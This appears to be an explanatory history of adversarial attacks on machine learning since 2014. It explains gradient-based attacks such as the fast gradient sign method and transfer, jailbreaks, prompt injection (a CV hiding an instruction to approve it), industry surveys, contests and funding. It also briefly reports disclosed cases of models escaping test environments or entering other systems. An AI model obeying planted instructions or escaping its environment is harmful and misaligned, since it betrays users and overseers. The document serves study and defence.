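# Adversarial attacks on machine learning since 2014: industry's response, research funding and the dispute over a remedy

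## What adversarial attacks are and how they came to light

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system fail by giving it an input designed for that purpose. Machine-learning systems learn from examples. For example, a developer collects a million labelled photographs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program (its weights) until the program labels most of them correctly. The program then usually does well on new, ordinary photographs, but it can do very badly on photographs altered to exploit its weaknesses. Programs that sort email, transcribe speech, scan files for viruses or hold conversations can fail in the same way.

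Security researchers were studying adversarial attacks by 2004. The attacks drew wide attention about ten years later, when researchers found that they worked on deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most current AI. They have since been shown to work on chatbots too. The US standards agency NIST (2025), which publishes a taxonomy of these attacks, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 on a single preprint server. Many defences in that literature seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack.

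The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reproduces an early one, a photograph of a dog that AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, classifies as an ostrich after someone has added a faint pattern to it. A person sees the same dog in the original and altered photographs. The survey exaggerates the pattern to make it visible in print.

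### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Calling a system "robust" means little without specifying which attacks it resists. Security engineers do this with a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, a criminal with an infected PDF file wants a virus scanner to pass the file as clean. The criminal may know roughly which features of a file the scanner counts, and can add material to the file but cannot remove any without risking damage to it. A scanner that resists this criminal might still fail against one who has a copy of the scanner to practise on.

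A threat model also specifies when the attack happens. In *evasion*, the attacker controls only the inputs to a finished model. In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data beforehand. One example in NIST's taxonomy is buying some of the web domains that a training set points to and replacing the pages. In *model theft*, or model extraction, the attacker sends a model carefully chosen queries to work out its parameters or design. In its usual narrow sense, "adversarial attack" means only evasion.

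For images, the limit on an attacker's changes is usually a single number, the *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon). Under the max norm, a very common measure, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A typical budget is 8/255. Colour values in an ordinary digital image run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change a value of 120 to anything between 112 and 128, and may change every value in the image by this much at once. Spam needs a different measure, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the advertisement stops making sense. *Position*, a critical essay on the state of the field by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes resisting attacks within the image budget as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A classifier that resists them may still misread a road sign with a few stickers on it, since a sticker changes a small patch of the image by far more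 than 8/255.

A model's *clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right, and its *robust accuracy* is the share it still gets right under a specified attack. The two can differ greatly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. It got 98.4% of the clean digits right, but only 1% under attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

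Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A *white-box* attacker has the model's internals, as anyone does who downloads a model with published weights. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, gave an early demonstration of a black-box attack, described in a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). He sent himself one message 10,000 times, each copy with a fixed number of random words added, and used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter that worked out which words helped most. The method used only the first filter's verdicts. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically succeed against modern image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries.

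The gray box falls between these two cases. An attacker who knows what kind of model to expect can collect similar data, train a stand-in, attack the stand-in with full knowledge of it and try the result on the real target. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two of its early contributors, doubt that any attacker starts with no knowledge of the target. For example, someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it works on pixels and was trained on photographs of animals.

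The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but it is useful to researchers studying the worst case. A defence that works only while attackers don't know about it tends not to last, so evaluators also ask for *adaptive* attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence being tested.

### From spam filters to deep networks

In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that almost all data-mining algorithms assumed the process producing the data was unaffected by the person mining it. But spammers and fraudsters alter what they send until the classifier misses it, so a filter that did well in the laboratory can get worse quickly once in use.

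Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek took up the same problem immediately afterwards. Both groups worked on linear filters, which give each word a weight, add up the weights in a message and compare the total with a threshold. A spammer who misspells a few suspicious words, or adds a few harmless ones, shifts the total while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli count these altered messages as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They also recount that in 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached images, where word filters could not detect it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise to counter it.

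Biggio and Roli wrote their history partly out of irritation that many papers on deep networks gave 2014 as the start of the field. They thought this led newcomers to rediscover things that security researchers had long known. Their complaint is fair, since a major conference hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007. NIST traces the field back further, to theoretical work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1988. But the early attacks worked only on linear classifiers and a few closely related models, so people could still hope that more complicated models would be harder to fool.

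Battista Biggio and colleagues (2017) treated evasion as an optimisation problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they posted as a preprint four years later. Their classifier computes a score g(x) for a file x and labels the file malicious if the score is above zero. The attacker starts from a malicious file x₀ and looks for the file x with the lowest g(x) within a set distance of x₀. The attacker seeks the lowest score because the defender could catch a file scoring just below zero by lowering the threshold slightly.

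The attacker searches by gradient descent, repeatedly making the small change that lowers the classifier's score fastest and pulling the file back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it strays outside. Biggio and colleagues noticed that the score can behave almost arbitrarily in regions where the classifier has seen no training data. It can even go flat, leaving the search stuck with a file that is still classified as malicious. They added a term that draws the search towards known legitimate files, and called it mimicry.

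The method worked on both digit images and PDF malware. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises experiments in which an image that a human would plainly read as a 3 was reliably classified as a 7. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords to a PDF was enough to evade a linear detector, and non-linear detectors were also vulnerable, contrary to an earlier report. Neural networks were harder to fool. Attacks on them did poorly without the mimicry term but very well with it, provided the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

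In December 2013 Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, and several colleagues reported the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition, which they had found independently. They also used optimisation, but to search for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. The example of the dog and the ostrich comes from this work, which also introduced the term "adversarial examples". On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the changes were too small for the human eye to detect. An image that fooled one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training data.

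That last finding, *transfer*, probably had the largest practical consequences. It meant that the fault was not peculiar to one trained network, and that an attacker with no access to a target could build adversarial examples on another model and expect a fair number of them to work.

### Which way to push each pixel

Both 2013 attacks rely on the gradient, and so does most of what came after, so the mechanism is worth going through slowly.

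Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce the *loss*, L, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Backpropagation calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the loss, and the training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and runs the same calculation on the input. The result, the input gradient ∇L, has one entry for every pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether brightening or darkening the pixel would make the answer more wrong.

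Szegedy and colleagues used this information in a slow, careful search. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and x′ the adversarial one. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full limit ε. If the loss were linear, no attack within a max-norm limit could increase it more, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. This is the *fast gradient sign method*, and it takes a single pass of backpropagation. Later attacks mostly repeat the step in smaller sizes and bring the image back within the limit each time. This procedure is known as projected gradient descent and is close to what Biggio's group had done with files.

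A linear classifier shows why changes too small to see can add up. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, enough for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, and each input has a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02. The classifier multiplies every input by its weight and adds up the results to get a score s, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns into a confidence. For one image the score is +1, so the classifier is 73% confident of the correct answer.

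The attacker may change each input by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The gradient of the loss for the correct answer has the opposite sign to the weight at each input, so the formula subtracts 0.01 where the weight is positive and adds 0.01 where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2.0, from +1 to −1. Confidence in the correct answer drops to 27%, and the classifier now gives the wrong one.

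Random noise of the same size would do almost no harm, because the damage depends on the direction of each change. If each input moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.02, a hundredth as much.

In general the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The budget ε stays put while n grows, so a large enough input makes even a tiny budget dangerous. (This assumes that the weights do not shrink as the inputs multiply. If they do, the effect grows more slowly.)

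Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear classifiers, behave enough like them to be vulnerable in the same way, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They tested this idea by running the one-step attack on several models. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs. The confidence figure is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers.

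| Model under attack | Data | ε | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (a linear classifier) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout (a deep network) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF (a strongly non-linear model) | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The last row shows an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It was still wrong more than half the time, but it assigned almost no confidence to its wrong answers. Such networks also generalise poorly, which is why nobody simply switched to them. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network, a budget of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label of a photograph.

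Until then the usual guess had been that deep networks were too non-linear, with wrong answers scattered in small pockets across the space of possible images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that pockets would not explain transfer, because two separately trained networks should not make the same errors if those errors were accidents of a wildly irregular function. Shared errors would be expected if both networks resembled the same underlying linear classifier. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong answer 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for maxout and an RBF network. Averaging over many models did not remove the errors either, as a committee of twelve networks still misread 91.1% of the digits designed to fool it. The three researchers conceded that linearity did not account for every shared mistake.

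This was the 2014 explanation, but there are others. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of its premise. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined together, and the strict form of the argument requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece. In the test they did not, and the path between them crossed significantly more joins than a path in a random direction. This seems to rule out the strict form. A looser one might still hold, since a surface can have many joins and still slope roughly the same way throughout. The attack works whichever account is right. Other researchers think the cause is patterns in the data that really do predict the label but that people cannot see.

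### From images to language models

For most of the decade after 2013, the standard problem was how to fool a model by making a small change to an image. The problem was artificial, but researchers could agree on what counted as success. Rando and colleagues argue that this clarity disappeared when the field turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

One new problem is the *jailbreak*, an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model might answer a request presented as role-play that it would otherwise refuse. Attacks on images have a perturbation budget, which keeps the altered picture close to the original, because a model that answers "dog" after a cat is swapped for a dog has made no mistake. Such a limit makes no sense for jailbreaks, because the output is unacceptable whatever the input was, and the attacker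 may type anything.

Success is also harder to measure. The usual figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal, and researchers mostly use another language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Rando and colleagues object that many of these automatic judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless, and that attackers can fool the judges too.

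Gradients are also less useful for attacking text, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Automated searches tended to produce gibberish, and Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that skilled people working by hand still found better jailbreaks than algorithms did. Much of this manual work is *red teaming*, in which developers look for weaknesses in their own systems, or invite others to, before attackers find them.

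In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. David C thinks programmers tend to mistake prompt injection for a form of SQL injection.

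The category they use is SQL injection, an old database weakness in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers fix this properly by passing the visitor's text to the database separately, in a form that the database can never execute. This works because databases already treat commands and data differently.

A language model does not process instructions separately from data. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes which one is likely to come next, adds that token to the end and starts again. When a company builds an email assistant on such a model, its software joins the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of the incoming emails into one sequence. Labels can mark where an email begins and ends, but they are also tokens in that sequence, and nothing in the model reserves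 one part for instructions and another for data. NIST also attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

Developers can make an attack harder by training a model to give the company's instructions priority or by marking untrusted text more clearly. David C objects that these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks, so prompt injection may never get a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

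## How technology companies responded, 2014 to 2026

The first corporate response came from research laboratories at Google and OpenAI, because those companies employed many of the people who had made adversarial examples famous. Szegedy worked at Google. Ian Goodfellow, who devised the one-step attack with two colleagues, helped write OpenAI's 2017 statement on the problem. He was at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, when the group reported on a contest held later that year. These companies published papers, gave away software and invited outsiders to attack one another's work, but there is much less evidence that they changed their products.

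### Shared tools and public contests, 2014 to 2018

Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, a security researcher, built CleverHans, a free library of attacks that developers can run on their own models. Shared, tested attacks make it easier for researchers to tell whether a new defence survived because it is good or because the attack was badly programmed. IBM released a similar library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and university groups at MIT and Tübingen released others. In *Ares*, a paper from Stony Brook University and IBM Research, Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022) object that these libraries test a model only against a fixed attack, whereas real attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

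In February 2017 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no commercial product, published the blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*. It described the problem as a concrete part of AI safety that researchers could work on in the short term, and as hard enough to need a serious effort. It said that only two methods had provided a significant defence, and that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both.

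One defense was adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against a model and train it to answer them correctly. The other, defensive distillation, uses two models. The first learns from ordinary labels, such as "cat", and the second learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, such as 90% cat and 8% dog. The second model's output then changes more smoothly as the image changes, which gives an attacker less information about which changes will fool the model.

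The post uses a thought experiment to explain why defences look better than they are. Suppose a model reports that a picture is 99.9% likely to be an aeroplane and 0.1% likely to be a cat. An attacker can use the gradient to find changes to the picture that raise the cat figure. If the developer makes the model report only "aeroplane", slight changes no longer affect the output, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction and the usual attacks stall.

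A model that stops reporting probabilities still misreads every picture it misread before. An attacker can find those pictures by practising on a stand-in model that does report probabilities. Researchers call it *gradient masking* when a defence hides the gradient without fixing the errors. OpenAI's researchers found that adversarial training and defensive distillation both did this by accident, since examples built on another model often succeeded where a direct attack failed. Every strategy they had tested blocked one kind of attack but left an opening for an attacker who knew about the defence.

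Researchers could not be relied on to test their own defences, however honest they were. Google Brain tried to address this with a contest at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the contest was less conclusive than a mathematical proof but much closer to real security work than a test run by the defence's own inventor.

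The final round had 91 attacks designed to cause any wrong answer, 65 designed to cause a particular wrong answer, and 107 defences. The organisers ran them on 5,000 photographs that no team had seen. Each attack had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images. It could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255, and the limit was drawn at random for each batch. Attackers could not send queries to the defences, so they had to fool models they had never seen.

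The organisers ranked defences by the share of images they classified correctly, averaged over all the attacks. After the contest they also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that caused it the most errors.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (Tsinghua University) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
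| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Google's best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The last column matters more for security, because a real attacker would look for the attack that works. The average also makes the defences look stronger than they were, because it includes attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer, which were much weaker. The entry in 24th place did best by the worst-case measure, but it still got nearly half the images wrong. Google's own baseline, a network hardened with a form of adversarial training, failed almost completely against one of the attacks. Google published that result along with the rest.

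The winning defence used a second neural network to remove the adversarial pattern from an image before the image reached the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues noted that such defences can work in practice when the attacker doesn't know about them, but that earlier work had shown them failing when the attacker does. The contest's rules therefore favoured this defence. The best attack fooled the defences 78% of the time on average, but no attack fooled the most resistant defence more than 34% of the time.

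Google researchers proposed a harder test in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), with no limit on pixel changes. In the proposed contest, a model only had to tell a bird from a bicycle. It could decline to answer if it was unsure, but a single confident mistake would count as a broken defence. Attackers could submit any picture that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle, taken from any angle or altered in any way. The organisers offered small prizes to the first team to break each selected defence, and a large prize for the first defence to go 90 days without being broken.

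A child could do this task perfectly. The contest also moved the standard closer to that of ordinary computer security, where one successful attack shows that a defense is faulty.

### What other companies were doing, 2019 to 2022

Most organisations that use machine learning don't run research laboratories, and few were following these contests. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their models. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were cybersecurity companies.

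All 28 organizations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, only three said they secured those systems, and the other 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives the number without tools as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its results. Only five of the 28 had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing emails and malware, and said adversarial attacks looked "futuristic".

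The interviewers asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose data poisoning and six chose model theft. Only two chose adversarial examples, which had attracted most of the research, and nobody chose adversarial objects in the physical world. Kumar and colleagues suggested that poisoning stood out because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse in 2016. They also pointed out that none of the organisations seemed to make products such as cars or drones, for which a doctored road sign would matter. The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the exact figures are a little unreliable, but a counting error is unlikely to explain the gap between ten and two.

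The interviews also showed confusion over who was responsible for security. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software from companies such as Google and Facebook had already been tested against attacks. Ten organisations rented their machine learning from cloud providers, which included Microsoft, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. However, the platforms' own researchers were calling the problem unsolved.

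The sample of 28 organisations was small and left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. It probably makes industry look better prepared than it was, because 22 of them worked in security-sensitive fields.

Kumar and colleagues wanted to adapt Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle to machine learning. Microsoft developed this routine after a computer worm called Code Red spread through its server software in 2001. In early 2002 the company stopped developing new software for two months and put security experts to work alongside its programmers. The routine became standard across the industry, and Kumar and colleagues credit it with a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista. They proposed similar practices for machine learning, including logs that would let an investigator reconstruct an attack, a numbering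 system for weaknesses and regular red teaming.

They also asked for a catalogue of known attacks, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, a widely used list of intruders' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. In late 2020 researchers at Microsoft, MITRE, IBM, Nvidia and other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in the same format as ATT&CK. MITRE later expanded it under the name ATLAS. The catalogue let security teams describe attacks on models in the same terms as attacks on servers, though it didn't prevent attacks by itself.

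In early 2020, Kumar and colleagues credited Facebook with the first AI red team in industry and described the practice as otherwise unexplored. In their scheme, developers estimate how much damage an attack would do, and an independent team tries the attack to estimate how likely it is.

In The Next Web's *Adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb, but no one cares* (2021), the technology writer Ben Dickson looked for records of attacks on real products. None of the more than 145,000 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database concerned adversarial attacks or adversarial examples. A search there for "machine learning" found five entries, mostly ordinary web flaws in software that included a model, though one was about copying a model. GitHub listed 41 security advisories for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, mostly for ordinary coding bugs. HackerOne, a platform through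 which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, had nothing on adversarial attacks. By contrast, Dickson counted about 1,100 preprints on the subject in 2020.

Dickson took the empty database as evidence of neglect. It could also mean that there were few attacks to report or, as Dickson's own explanation of the technical difficulty suggests, that adversarial weaknesses are hard to record in this type of database. It works well for a flaw that someone can trace to a line of code and patch, but an adversarial weakness is spread over millions of parameters, and an attack that works in one light may fail in another. The empty database is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks happened and better evidence that companies had no routine for reporting them.

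### Why the defences stayed on the shelf

Three groups of researchers asked the people who build models what they knew. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* drew on 15 interviews. People mentioned an ordinary security measure, such as passwords or encryption, in 13 of them, and a measure that would help against adversarial attacks in eight. They had often built in measures of the second kind for other reasons and did not think of them as security. Nine of the 15 believed that they had working defences.

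One interviewee in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) described criminals who committed fraud by exploiting gaps in an AI system, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning. Spammers had been doing something similar since 2004. Some practitioners who reported no attacks may have seen them and called them fraud.

A larger study by Boenisch and colleagues covered 72 practitioners. According to the summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), it found low awareness of security and privacy threats because practitioners put making the system work ahead of security.

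Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, investigated what keeps practitioners from defending machine-learning models against attack. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through a freelancing site and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place.

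People learned what their projects, employers and courses required, which rarely included adversarial attacks. Company security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing. No participant had come across adversarial attacks in an online course, and only a few had at university, all on master's degrees. Clients rarely knew enough to ask about them. Some participants found the academic papers hard to follow or could not see how to use them in a working system. One thought perhaps one practitioner in ten could read them.

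The same participant, a data scientist who worked on military intelligence data, was the only one who recalled being assigned a task that involved adversarial attacks. Attacks were common in that work, but the subject sounded like a "boogeyman" to many commercial engineers. Even in the military work, clients did not ask for protection, and the data scientist's team had to raise the matter with them.

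Mink and colleagues grouped the barriers into three kinds: a lack of motivation and teaching, difficulty in judging the risk, and company goals that rewarded other work. The first is probably the easiest to fix, as several participants became interested once the interviewer explained the problem. Judging the risk is harder. Managers who can't estimate the likelihood of an attack have no good way to decide what a defence is worth, and the public databases didn't help.

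The three interview studies found different shares of companies with defences, partly because they measured different things. Three of 25 organisations told Microsoft that they secured their systems, whereas in 2021 a measure that would help came up in eight of 15 interviews. None of the samples was representative, but all three studies found that deliberate protection against adversarial attacks was rare.

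Ahmed and colleagues put some of the blame on researchers. Most papers assumed a white-box attacker, but commercial models usually sit behind layers of ordinary computer security, and a company may do better to strengthen those layers than to harden the model. Practitioners were also unwilling to give up accuracy. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on small photographs, adversarial training raised one network's accuracy under attack from about 2% to 52% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 93% to 83%. A company that used this method would have a model that misread more ordinary pictures, in order to defend against an attack it might never face.

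This argument is strong for a private classifier on a company's own servers, but weaker for a model that anyone can query or download, because an attacker can practise on a copy.

### Language models and the White House promises, 2023 to 2026

With chatbots, the companies that made the models had to deal with adversarial attacks themselves. Makers of image classifiers usually sold them to other businesses, which decided how to use them, but chatbot makers often serve the public directly and take the blame when someone gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

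In July 2023 leading AI companies made a set of promises to the US government. The first, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to conduct internal and external red teaming (testing by attack) in areas such as misuse, risks to society and national security, including biological and cyber threats. Apple joined the 15 earlier signatories a year later, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

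The promises were voluntary and narrow. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then released. That excluded the image classifiers and fraud filters that researchers had been attacking for a decade, as well as the chatbots people were already using. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

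Security companies saw a market in protecting AI systems. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. All three start-ups sold software for testing AI systems or screening their inputs. Customers could now buy some protection from their usual security supplier, which partly answered the complaint Microsoft had heard in 2020.

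AI companies also became more open about the limits of their own defences. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote, about an agent it already offered to the public, that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved, and compared it with scams and social engineering. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same conclusion that month. OpenAI had been equally pessimistic in its 2017 post, but it had no customers then who could be harmed.

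Leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the next White House agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is also voluntary and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft did not sign even though its researchers had done much to bring adversarial attacks to industry's attention.

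The signatories made no explicit promise to test their models by attacking them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, and none mentions red teaming, jailbreaks or prompt injection. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), particularly around cyber, biological and chemical threats. They also promised to make sure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check that these controls work.

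The accord was mainly a response to models that misbehave without anyone attacking them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments or into other people's systems.

The accord might still apply to adversarial attacks indirectly. An agent that follows instructions planted in an email and then opens a private database has accessed a system in an unintended way, so a company that takes the first commitment seriously would have to consider prompt injection. An auditor who wants to know whether a safeguard works might try to break it. But the auditor could also read the company's records instead, since the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

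In early December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those standards could include adversarial testing. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

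### What changed in the products

For classifiers, the clearest changes were in the resources available to developers rather than in the products themselves. A developer in 2022 could download free attack software, look up known techniques in ATLAS and read a large literature on defences, none of which was possible in 2014. Using these resources was voluntary, and most of the developers interviewed did not. No one in these studies described a customer who had refused to buy a model because it was easy to fool.

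Companies that sell language models have gone further, because their customers encounter the problem directly. They train models to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and restrict what an agent may do without permission. These measures have not removed the weakness behind prompt injection, but companies have still connected the models to email, web browsers and company files.

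## Who has paid for the research

Google and OpenAI themselves paid for much of the early work on adversarial examples. University researchers relied on grants and contracts, and the largest on public record came from three American funders. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports university science in general. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for ambitious research on behalf of the Pentagon. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, makes grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI, among other causes.

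In 2018 NSF made its main award, $9,979,647 over five years, to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, a partnership of American universities led by Penn State. The centre aimed to protect trained models from adversarial inputs, which included measuring how robust models are and what resources an attack requires. It also aimed to develop training methods that withstand tampering with the data, and to study abuses such as the automatic production of convincing fakes, along with ways to stop people copying a model by querying it.

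That brief covered much more than fooling image classifiers. It also matched industry's concerns, since the companies Microsoft interviewed for its 2020 paper worried most about data poisoning and model theft.

### DARPA pays for defences

In February 2019 DARPA launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. The agency illustrated the danger with self-driving car software that misread an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Hava Siegelmann, the programme's manager, said in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities", and that machine learning had to become "incapable of being deceived".

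DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), followed six days later and was much less confident. It described an arms race in which attackers got past each new defence, and a field that appeared "increasingly pessimistic" because defending a model might be far harder than attacking it. Some recent theory suggested that attacks on deep networks were inevitable.

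DARPA thought adversarial training was promising because it protected against any attack within a chosen limit, whatever method the attacker used. But the training was slow and protected only against changes measured in the way the developer had chosen.

DARPA refused to pay for work aimed solely at particular attacks. It wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and a testbed for comparing those defences in realistic scenarios. The scenarios could involve poisoned training data, stickers on a street sign, or an attacker who knew almost nothing about the target. Every team had to defend still images and either audio or video, and report how much time and computing power its methods needed, since published attacks often assumed unlimited amounts of both.

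Researchers are poor judges of their own defences, a problem Google Brain had tried to solve with its 2017 contest. The programme dealt with it by barring any organisation that won money to build defences from also winning the contract to evaluate them.

A second rule is harder to defend. GARD's teams had to rely on published attacks, and designing new ones, including adaptive attacks, was out of scope. DARPA did include any attack published during the programme's four years, so the tests could get harder as the literature grew.

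Budget documents show part of GARD's cost. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $6.1 million for fiscal year 2019 and a request of $17.2 million for 2020. That request was nearly 8% of what DARPA sought for mathematics and computer science that year, and slightly more than the $16.8 million for its Machine Common Sense programme. The Pentagon requested $10 million for 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

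Those three years add up to $33.3 million, mostly in budget requests, which can differ from what an agency finally spends. GARD also ran in 2021, 2022 and 2023. If each of those years cost between $10 million and $17 million, the whole programme cost between $63 million and $85 million. By comparison, DARPA says it has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through its AI Next campaign.

In April 2020 Intel and Georgia Tech announced that they would lead one of the GARD teams. Intel was the prime contractor in what it described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort, and Georgia Tech said its share was $1.3 million. The team worked on object detectors, which find things in a picture and draw a box around each. Polo Chau, who led Georgia Tech's side, had earlier shown with colleagues that an attack could make a detector fail to detect a stop sign.

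The team planned to check whether a scene makes sense. The software would treat it as suspicious if people were floating in the air and overlapping in odd ways, or if an object vanished from a video and then came back. It would also look for the parts of an object and check that they fit the label. An attacker would have to pass all of these checks at once. Georgia Tech noted at the time that there were no known real-world attacks on object detectors.

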